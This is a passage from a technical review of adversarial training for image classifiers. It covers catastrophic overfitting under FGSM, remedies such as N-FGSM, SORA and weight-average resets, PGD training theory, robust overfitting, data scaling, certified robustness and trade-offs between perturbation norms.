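Collapsed networks had a few weights far larger than their layer's average, much like the small network that a single filter came to dominate. As a second remedy, Zhao and colleagues therefore added a penalty that rises steeply when a weight's distance from the layer's average size exceeds about ten times that average. All three runs at 16/255 then stayed stable and ended with an average accuracy of 15.70% under AutoAttack. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights did not prevent the collapse.

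The same penalty also helped with poisoned data unrelated to FGSM. In "unlearnable" datasets, every training image carries an added pattern specific to its class, so networks learn the pattern and fail on clean images. With patterns of strength 4/255, the penalty raised accuracy on clean images from 17.5% to 86.7%. At 8/255 it reached only 46.6%, while adversarial training reached 86.3%. Outlier weights therefore seem to accompany weak patterns but not strong ones.

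### Drift that the training loss does not detect

Pan studied how the weights move during the collapse. Every 100 batches of a plain FGSM run, Pan saved both the current weights w and their exponential moving average w̄. After each batch, the average is updated as

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

Many training programs already keep such an average because it often performs better than the latest weights. The table compares the last save before the collapse with the next one, 100 batches later.

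| Measurement on the current weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A network using the averaged weights kept between 44% and 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. (For this test, Pan had to recompute the statistics that the network uses to rescale its activations. Without that step, the averaged network only guesses.)

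Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM examples at each point. Along twelve such lines, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Along the six lines from after the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. The collapsed end did not have a lower training loss than the robust end.

Pan's measurements show that in this run no barrier separates the robust minimum from the degenerate one that Tramèr and colleagues described. Training loss is almost flat along the path between them, so gradient descent does little to move the weights back toward the robust minimum. Pan concludes that random variation between batches makes the weights drift away from it.

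The averaged weights survive partly because they change slowly. Weights from the latest 100 batches make up only about 5% of the average, so a sudden drift barely moves it. But this delay cannot fully explain their survival, because ten epochs after a collapse, weights from before it make up only about 15% of the average. Pan examined 11 collapses in published CIFAR-10 training logs. In four of them, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights. In the other seven, it did not collapse within 100 epochs.

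Pan's explanation is that the drift has no consistent direction, so averaging the weights cancels its effects. The formal argument is a rough sketch, and it assumes both that the drift is statistically stable and that it grows with time, which contradict each other. If the weights wandered farther and farther at random, their average would wander too, so the explanation works only if the weights keep fluctuating around the robust region.

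The shortcut and drift accounts differ on whether anything pushes the network towards collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe a pull towards easy features, while Pan describes movement that the loss hardly affects. The two may be compatible for plain FGSM training, because Pan finds that the drift has a consistent direction there, which eventually shifts the average. A preference for easy features could explain that direction, but neither paper tests this.

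### Longer perturbations

N-FGSM, published in 2022, changes random-start FGSM in two ways. It draws the starting noise from a wider range, usually −2ε to +2ε, and it does not clip the final perturbation to ±ε. The gradient step still has size ε.

If the noise and the step are unrelated, the average squared change to a pixel is (2ε)²/3 + ε², or about 2.33ε². The Euclidean length of the perturbation is then about 1.53ε√n, compared with ε√n for plain FGSM and an average of at most 0.89ε√n for the usual random start. N-FGSM therefore prevents the collapse with much longer perturbations. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues cite this as evidence against the idea that a random start works by shortening the perturbation.

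N-FGSM and GradAlign also prevented the collapse on images with added patterns, although some pattern strengths required more noise for N-FGSM or a stronger penalty for GradAlign. Curvature fell as either the noise or the penalty increased, so the two methods seem to affect the network similarly despite working differently.

### Changing the norm

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, noticed that single-step training collapsed when they limited the largest change to any pixel, but not when they limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Mehouachi and Jabari, in *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, restrict this observation to small perturbations. The two limits belong to one family, the p-norms:

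‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is the Euclidean length, and as p grows it approaches the largest single change. If the loss is linear with gradient g, the best perturbation for a given p is

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For very large p, the exponent q − 1 is close to zero and every pixel moves by ε, as in FGSM. For p = 2, each pixel moves in proportion to its slope. In the paper's experiments, fixing p at 32 or more delayed the collapse but did not rule it out. Smaller fixed values prevented it but gave less robust networks.

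They therefore let the gradient determine p during training. Their main measure is a form of the participation ratio, a quantity borrowed from quantum mechanics:

(‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

The method estimates how many pixels carry the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, the estimate ranges from 1, when only one slope is nonzero, to 3,072, when all slopes have the same size. When a few pixels carry most of the gradient, FGSM still moves all the others by the full ε, so its perturbation points in a very different direction from the gradient. The method uses a smaller p in that case. It needs no noise, penalty or additional gradient.

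Mehouachi and Jabari believe that concentrated gradients cause the collapse when the limit applies to each pixel. Their evidence does not fully separate the effect of the norm from the effect of the perturbation's size. In the comparison that suggested the idea, the Euclidean budget was 32/255, or about 0.13, while an FGSM perturbation at 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Lowering p also shortens the perturbation. At p = 32, its greatest possible length on CIFAR-10 is already 22% below that of FGSM. The added patterns could induce a collapse under a Euclidean limit too.

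### Adapting the step size

*SORA* traces the collapse to attacks that always use the same large step. One CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM was 38.2% accurate under FGSM at a budget of 3/255 and 91.3% at 5/255, but close to 0% under PGD at both budgets. The network had adapted to certain step lengths and was easy to fool at others.

The proposed method, also called SORA, estimates how far a step should go before the loss begins to fall. Suppose the loss rises along the attack direction with a certain slope, and that after a step of length α the slope is r times what it was at the start. If the loss follows a parabola, it peaks at

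α* = α / (1 − r)

In the earlier toy example, the slopes at the clean image and at the full FGSM step were equal and opposite, so r = −1. The formula then gives half the full step, which is where the classifier's score was lowest. For a linear loss, r = 1 and the formula sets no limit.

Both slopes take almost no extra computation, because the attack already computes the first and training already runs backpropagation on the attacked image, which gives the second. SORA averages r over recent batches and uses the average to set α* for the next batch, replacing α with 0.02 (about 5/255) and capping α* at 2ε. It then draws a separate step size between zero and α* for each pixel value.

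A drop in the cosine between the same two gradients can be an early sign of collapse. In one plain FGSM run, the drop began around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step almost all the time, so its estimate of curvature made little difference. The estimate mattered on PathMNIST, a dataset of small medical images, where SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and N-FGSM kept only 1.9%. Without the adaptive step, SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%.

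That comparison favours SORA somewhat, because two of its settings were tuned on PathMNIST, while the other methods used their published settings. With its step halved, N-FGSM reached 37.1% under PGD on PathMNIST, but the same change lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet for which SORA had not been tuned, SORA reached 18.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 15.5% for N-FGSM.

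### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan's remedy follows from the finding that the averaged weights stay robust: when the current weights lose robustness, replace them with the average. Many training programs already run ten-step PGD on held-out images after every epoch to choose the best version of the network. The reset rule uses that number:

1. Record the best accuracy under PGD so far.
2. If the latest accuracy is more than 8 points below it, set the weights to their moving average and continue training.
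3. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and allow no more than five in total.

The threshold of 8 points comes from earlier runs, in which accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best during healthy training but dropped by at least 9.6 in the first epoch of every collapse. The timing of the reset is critical, as one run shows. With a threshold of 8, its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average already included some of the damaged weights, and final accuracy was 7.94%. Resetting the same run at a fixed epoch, regardless of its accuracy, gave 49.99%, so the averaged weights, rather than the accuracy check, make the recovery possible.

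The reset rule does not fix plain FGSM training. The averaged network gets worse as the weights do, so each reset returns training to a weaker starting point. With the rule, accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.34%, about the same as the best averaged network without resets. When Pan removed the limit on resets, the rule triggered 68 times in 100 epochs.

Pan therefore combined resets with a different training method, which also uses a single gradient step from a random start but applies the ordinary loss to the clean images and adds two penalties on the difference between the network's scores for clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of four with them. The four runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only one of them triggered a reset. Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible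 with a failure rate as high as 53%.

The rule also works only if the check detects the collapse. In one run without resets, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw a different detection failure on ImageNet-100 with added patterns, where PGD found no adversarial examples after a collapse but AutoAttack did.

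### How the remedies compare

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The two columns come from different training procedures, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Training | What it changes | In *SORA* | In Pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | – | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| FGSM, random start | starting point | 14.2% | 43.1% |
| GradAlign | loss, to keep gradients aligned | 42.5% | 48.0% |
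| N-FGSM | more noise, no cut-off | 44.0% | 47.8% |
| SORA | step size | 44.0% | – |
| Pan's method with resets | loss, and weights after a collapse | – | 50.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | number of attack steps | 46.5% | – |
| PGD with averaged weights | attack steps and weights | – | 50.5% |

Plain FGSM does better in the second column because that procedure tests the best network from the whole run, not the last one. The random-start average of 14.2% includes runs that collapsed.

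N-FGSM and SORA take about as much compute as plain FGSM, with two forward and two backward passes per batch. They perform almost equally well on CIFAR-10, so the reason to prefer SORA would be its results on the harder datasets. Pan's method needs a third forward pass. It took 1.05 hours per run, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster methods and about 2 hours for PGD training.

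On CIFAR-100, Pan's method reached 27.15% under AutoAttack, slightly above the 26.90% of PGD training with averaged weights. The rule never triggered a reset in those runs, so the result came from the two penalties. The penalties also need tuning, since accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 11.2% when one of them kept its CIFAR-10 setting.

No remedy has proved reliable in every setting. GradAlign prevented the collapse at a perturbation budget of 16/255 in its original experiments, but Zhao and colleagues found that training with it collapsed at that budget in all three of their runs.

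### Fine-tuning a network that is already robust

Plain FGSM is far more stable when training starts from a robust network. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took two large image models that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on five smaller datasets. Training did not collapse at 4/255 or 8/255, even without a random start.

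One study compared FGSM fine-tuning with seven-step PGD fine-tuning and tested both with ten-step PGD. One of the models, a Swin transformer, was on average 0.39 points less robust at 4/255 and 1.39 points less robust at 8/255 when fine-tuned with FGSM instead of PGD, but FGSM took a quarter of the time. The gap was also small under AutoAttack on the two datasets tested. On photographs of dog breeds at 8/255, average accuracy was 25.9% after FGSM fine-tuning and 26.4% after PGD fine-tuning. Neither a random start nor GradAlign helped, and GradAlign took about 50% longer.

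FGSM fine-tuning was more stable when Zhao and Bagchi trained less of the network. When they fine-tuned all the weights, overfitting to the attack began at 12/255, and at 16/255 FGSM was 10 points less robust than PGD. When they trained only the final layer, FGSM did not collapse even at 32/255. They suggest that training fewer weights keeps the network's features close to the originals. This fits the shortcut account, since a network that keeps its robust features cannot swap them for easier ones. Their main experiments all began with robust models, so the results do not show that FGSM fine-tuning is equally stable for a network with ordinary pretraining.

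## Do stronger training attacks remove the limits?

Training on PGD examples instead of FGSM examples makes networks more robust to iterative attacks, and current attacks stronger than PGD lower their measured accuracy only a little further. The larger problem is that a PGD-trained network can resist attacks on nearly all its training images but fail to resist them on a quarter to a half of its test images. Narrowing that gap has taken hundreds of millions of extra training images.

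### From one point to the whole box

Mądry and colleagues replied to the patching argument. PGD also trains on only one point per image at a time, but if that point has the highest loss in the box of allowed perturbations, a low loss there means a low loss everywhere in the box.

A classifier can mislabel an image only if it gives the correct class a probability of one half or less, which makes the cross-entropy loss at least log 2, or 0.693. If the worst-case loss averages 0.05 over the training images, then at most 0.05/0.693, or 7.2%, of those images can have an adversarial example anywhere in their boxes, whatever the attack. If the FGSM loss averages 0.05, the same limit applies only to the corners that FGSM picked.

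The guarantee depends on PGD finding the maximum loss, or close to it. Mądry and colleagues tested PGD from 100,000 random starts. The end points had almost equal losses but were about as far apart as random points in the box, and their directions from the original picture were almost perpendicular. On the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

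A box therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of similar height. All the peaks found on PGD-trained networks were much lower than those on ordinary networks. If training had only fixed the points it visited, some of the 100,000 starts should have led to high peaks elsewhere. This is the best evidence that PGD training does more than that, though it covers only a few pictures and only peaks that a gradient search can reach.

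### Danskin's theorem

Finding the worst perturbation is only half of the problem, because the trainer must also know how to change the weights. Adversarial training treats the perturbed image as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, says when this is legitimate. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss in the box around one image. If the loss has a continuous gradient with respect to the weights, and exactly one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum, then

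∇φ(θ) = ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

A small change in the weights may move the loss-maximizing perturbation δ*, but that shift has no first-order effect on the maximum loss. The trainer can therefore find δ*, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step.

PGD training meets these conditions only approximately. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps at zero, so the gradient is not continuous everywhere. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless because training practically never reaches exactly such a point. PGD also finds local maxima, which is a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues reply that each one is the true maximum within some smaller part of the box, so the update lowers the worst loss in that part. The theory then covers only that part, and only the experiments support the claim about the whole box.

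Training can stop altogether if the attack search gets stuck at a bad local solution. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with a single ReLU unit that should output 0. The worst allowed input is 1, but a gradient search can get stuck at input 0, where the loss is flat. The gradient with respect to the weight is also zero there, so the training step changes nothing.

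A different problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated that a training step using the gradient at any true maximum lowers the worst-case loss, if the step is small enough and the gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. To illustrate the problem, suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss. The gradient with respect to the weights is (1, 3) at the first and (1, −3) at the second. Moving the weights by −0.01 times the first gradient lowers the first loss by 0.10 but raises the second by 0.08, so the worst-case loss goes up. Lowering only the first weight by 0.01 would reduce both losses by 0.01.

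The almost equal peaks that PGD finds suggest that near-ties are common, though exact ties may be rare. Latorre and colleagues proposed a training method that takes ties into account, and on CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster than PGD early in training. But PGD gave better results for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which rescales activations. They write that current theory cannot explain why.

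### What PGD training achieved

Mądry and colleagues compared ordinary, FGSM and PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a standard residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide.

| Network | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
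| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Both FGSM-trained networks did better on FGSM examples than on clean images, which is the sign of label leaking, and neither had any robustness to PGD. Mądry and colleagues also computed PGD examples on one wide FGSM-trained network and tested them on another with a different random start. Accuracy was again 0.0%, so the weaknesses were not specific to one training run. On examples computed from an ordinary wide network, the second network's accuracy was 56.5%.

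"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" found FGSM a reasonable training attack at smaller perturbation budgets, where the loss is often close to linear. Later versions of FGSM training with a random start came within a few percentage points of PGD training's robust accuracy at 8/255.

Robust training also needs larger networks. A boundary that keeps whole boxes apart generally has to be more complicated than one that separates only their centres, even if it is flatter close to each image. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network whose two convolutional layers had two and four filters, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits with ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. Larger ones reached a lower loss on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network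 raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points and accuracy under PGD by 2.1.

The results were much better on MNIST. With a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a PGD-trained network labelled 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 93.2% under a 40-step attack like the one used in training. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters set every pixel below some brightness to zero, which erases small changes to the dark background. Mądry and colleagues tried to build such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test digit.

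### Attacks stronger than the training attack

A stronger attack can still find errors that the training attack misses. An attack with 100 steps and 20 random restarts reduced accuracy on MNIST from 93.2% to 89.3%.

For the best current networks, accuracy under PGD is only slightly higher than under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues tested theirs with 40 steps of PGD, using a loss based on the gap between class scores, and report that accuracy was usually about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. AutoAttack may also fail to find some inputs that fool a network, so RobustBench accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence and aims to list the lowest known accuracy for each model.

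### Why robustness needs more data

The gap in accuracy under attack between training images and new ones is much larger. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples until it classified almost all the attacked training images correctly. On attacked test images, its accuracy was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on the attacked training images. It was about 87% accurate on clean test images, so most of the drop was specific to attacked images.

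They used a simple model of data to show that a shortage of examples can cause such a gap. Each input has d features and a label of +1 or −1. In the simplest case, each feature equals the label plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The classifier multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results to get its weights w. It then labels an input x with the sign of w·x.

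Take d = 10,000, σ = 5 and an attacker who can change each feature by ε = 0.25. One feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but together the features are very informative. With perfect weights, all equal to 1, the margin averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of 500. As in logistic regression, the attack reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, here only 2,500. A very robust classifier therefore exists, but it remains to ask how many examples it takes to learn one. The table gives typical values calculated from these assumptions.

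| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Margin lost to the attack | Error, no attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | 10,170 | 0.004% | 53% |
| 2 | 2.93 | 7,330 | below 0.001% | 7% |
| 4 | 2.15 | 5,380 | below 0.001% | 0.03% |

The average clean margin is about 10,000 in every row because the errors in the weights mostly cancel when the classifier sums the features. Under attack the errors accumulate, because the attacker chooses the sign of each change based on the sign of the corresponding weight. Noise in the weights therefore makes the attack stronger even when it does little harm on clean inputs. A classifier trained on one example is almost perfect on clean inputs but no better than guessing under attack.

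The difference grows with the number of features. With 100 million features and σ = 50, one example is still enough on clean inputs, but bringing the error under attack below 1% takes about 120. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number needed under attack grows roughly in proportion to ε²√d when σ grows with the fourth root of d. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected error under attack of almost one half, about the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer. Within this model, a stronger training attack cannot make up for the missing data.

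The theorem gives no figure for photographs, and the number of examples needed depends on the structure of the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values needs no more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, which may explain both the good results on MNIST and the thresholding filters that PGD training produced. In experiments, adding a thresholding step greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robust training. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, clean accuracy stopped improving with more training images well before robust accuracy did.

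### Robust overfitting

Longer training can reduce robustness on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated PGD training on CIFAR-10 with the usual schedule, which reduces the learning rate (the size of each weight update) after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end, although loss on attacked training images fell throughout. They called this robust overfitting. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the training attack still works and the decline is gradual.

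| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust overfitting also occurred when the perturbation's Euclidean length was limited, with FGSM training, and with TRADES, a method that balances clean and robust accuracy. Changing the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent it. Wider networks overfitted too but were still more robust than narrow ones.

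The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of a ResNet-18 with the highest robust accuracy on them. That version had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best there. Early stopping also erased most of the apparent gains over plain PGD training since 2017. With it, plain PGD training reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES on the same architecture and against the same attack. The TRADES network had also been stopped early.

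Weight penalties and two common ways of altering training images were no better than early stopping. Only more data clearly helped. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled, the best robust accuracy rose to 59.8%.

### Generated images and the current records

Researchers now get most of their extra data from diffusion models, which generate images similar to their training images. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of generated images while training a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with only the original CIFAR-10 images, 71.3% with a 50:50 mix, and 73.8% with 90% generated images. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. These runs did not use early stopping,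 so part of the gain probably came from avoiding robust overfitting.

The table lists the strongest CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

| Source | Main change | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million different generated images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | larger vision transformer, 10,000 epochs | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Amini and colleagues | filter added to a trained network | 93.6% | 75.3% |

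The robustness record has hardly moved since 2024. In *MeanSparse* (2024), Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues took the network in the first row and suppressed small deviations of its internal features from their averages. This barely affects clean images but weakens adversarial perturbations. Bunzel still ranked the result first in July 2026. An October 2026 review, *Lipschitz Thinking*, names Bartoldson and colleagues' network as the most robust in tests, at 74%.

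On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, Amini and colleagues raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.56% to 62.12%. Scale matters there too, since adversarial training of a very large vision transformer on about a billion web images beat the previous record by 11.4 points.

Robustness still lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were, on average, 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

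### How much more scale could achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains at any scale. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images, and better images lower E.

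The formula showed that earlier record networks were too large for their amount of training data. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, was about one point more robust. Even with unlimited perfect images, the formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The 73.7% network took just over 10²¹, about a billionth as much. This long extrapolation is very uncertain, and a better training method could change it.

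The predicted ceiling may be below 100% partly because some attacked pictures no longer fit their labels. In a small study, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network got wrong. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the 727 pictures, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%. These pictures therefore explain much of the gap between the predicted ceiling and 100%, but only about six percentage points of the network's error rate.

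### What a guarantee requires

All these records were measured with attacks, so a better attack could lower them. A certified method proves that no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer for a given image. The exact solver that Wong and colleagues used on small MNIST networks does this, but it is too slow for large networks.

Lipschitz-bounded networks make the proof easy by limiting how fast their scores can change. Suppose the highest class score is 2 above the next, and the network's design ensures that this lead shrinks by at most 4 per unit of Euclidean distance. An attacker then has to move the image at least 2/4 = 0.5 units to change the answer. The proof needs no search and works for new images as well as training images. It shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so certified accuracy counts the test images that are both provably stable and correctly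 classified.

The guarantees cover much smaller perturbations than the tests above. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares networks trained without generated images and reports a highest certified accuracy of 49.0% on CIFAR-10, for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 108/255, or 0.42. The network with that result labels 71.6% of clean images correctly. An FGSM perturbation at 8/255 has a length of 1.74, so a Euclidean certificate would need a radius about four times as large to cover the whole box. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, trained with generated images, kept 86.1% accuracy under AutoAttack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, but nobody has proved that a better attack could not lower this figure.

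More data helps certified networks too. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that training on generated images has raised certified accuracy by up to eight points, and that in one set of CIFAR-10 experiments each doubling of the training set raised it by about five points.

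## Does the robustness extend to kinds of perturbation absent from training?

Adversarial training protects a network against some kinds of perturbation absent from training but gives almost no protection against others. A network that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot, shifts the image sideways or warps it slightly.

These failures differ from those of FGSM-trained networks under PGD. PGD searches the same box of allowed perturbations as FGSM, so it tests whether training achieved its goal. A rotation, a visible sticker, a colour shift or a larger budget takes the picture outside the box. The training objective does not cover that region, so even perfect training within the box would guarantee nothing there. For example, the network that Durgule trained at a budget of 0.1 mislabelled most pictures at twice that budget.

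Researchers used multi-step attacks to train all the adversarially trained networks described below, so the weakness of FGSM as a training attack cannot explain their failures. If PGD can fool an FGSM-trained network inside the box used in training, there is even less reason to expect that network to be robust outside it.

### Why one budget says little about another

On CIFAR-10, an FGSM perturbation at 8/255 has a Euclidean (L2) length of about 1.74, much more than the L2 budget of 0.5 that researchers often use. Yet some changes of length 0.5 still exceed the 8/255 limit, which allows each value to move by at most 8 levels. A change of that length moves each value by only 2.3 levels when spread evenly across the image, but if it is concentrated on one value, it moves that value by 127.5 levels, about sixteen times the limit.

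The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it allows even more concentrated attacks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used an L1 budget of 2,000 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. This budget can turn seven pixel values from black to white, but spread evenly across the image it would change each value by less than one level. Shifting a picture by one pixel can also turn points along an edge from black to white, although the picture looks the same.

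Two linear models show how a defence against one norm can weaken the defence against another. Suppose one has 100 weights of 0.1, and the other has a single weight of 1 and 99 zeros. The table shows how far an attacker can move each model's score.

| Attack | 100 weights of 0.1 | One weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, up to 0.1 per feature | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| L2, length up to 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| L1, total change up to 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

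The effect of an L∞ attack depends on the sum of the weights' magnitudes, while the effect of an L1 attack depends only on the largest magnitude. Training on FGSM examples penalises the sum, so it favours the model on the right, which is ten times as vulnerable to the L1 attack. A network can still become more robust in every norm if training shrinks all the slopes of its loss.

Recent measurements give mixed support to the idea that L1 attacks beat L∞-trained models by making large changes to individual pixels. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran L1 attacks with a limit on the change to any single pixel value. Against ordinary networks, no attack needed a limit above 32 brightness levels to keep at least 95% of its success. Against two L∞-trained vision transformers, an L1 version of Auto-PGD lost more than 5% of its success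 under every limit tested, even 64 levels, apparently because it needed the large changes that L∞ training never covers. But another L1 attack, SLIDE, kept all its success against one of these transformers with a limit of only 4 levels.

### A trade-off that no classifier can avoid

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data, no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks. In their example, each input has a label y of +1 or −1 and two sources of information about it:

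- One strong feature equals y most of the time.
- Many weak features each equal a small number η times y, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their sum averages 300 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum therefore gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An L∞ attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.06 can shift every weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the sum point to the wrong label, but can hardly move the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can shift the sum of the weak ones by at most 2.

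Suppose a classifier receives an input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. This could be a positive example after the L∞ attack or a negative example after the L1 attack, and the two inputs are identical. Either answer is wrong in one of the two cases, so the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100% and average 50%, no better than guessing.

The same approach nearly rules out joint robustness to L∞ changes and to small rotations and shifts. In that version, the features form a grid, and the attacker moves the strong feature to a position where the classifier cannot distinguish it from the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh note that real data are much more complicated, so these theorems do not show that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs.

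### Robustness to other norms

To measure the conflict in practice, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against one kind of attack and tested them against others. They used PGD for L∞ attacks and SLIDE, which they designed, for L1 attacks. Standard PGD in the L1 norm makes slow progress because it changes only one pixel at each step, so SLIDE changes many. The L∞ budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images, counting an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack of that type.

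| Dataset | Training | No attack | L∞ attacks | L1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| MNIST | L∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% |
| MNIST | L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% |

On MNIST, training against either L1 or L∞ perturbations gave no protection against the other. On CIFAR-10, training against either gave some protection against the other, but L1 training helped against L∞ perturbations far more than the reverse. The exact numbers depend on the budgets, since no L1 budget is the natural counterpart of an L∞ budget of 4/255.

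The MNIST failure was easy to miss with gradient-based attacks. The L∞-trained network still labelled 78.1% of digits correctly under an L2 version of PGD, but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's answers and no gradients. The gap comes from the thresholding filters that PGD training produces on MNIST. A black pixel has no effect on their output until an attacker raises it past about 0.3, when its effect appears suddenly. An L2 attacker can raise a black pixel that far, unlike an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3, but cannot use the gradient to find which pixels to raise. PGD training can therefore produce gradient masking too, in this case against attacks outside its own budget.

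### Rotations and shifts

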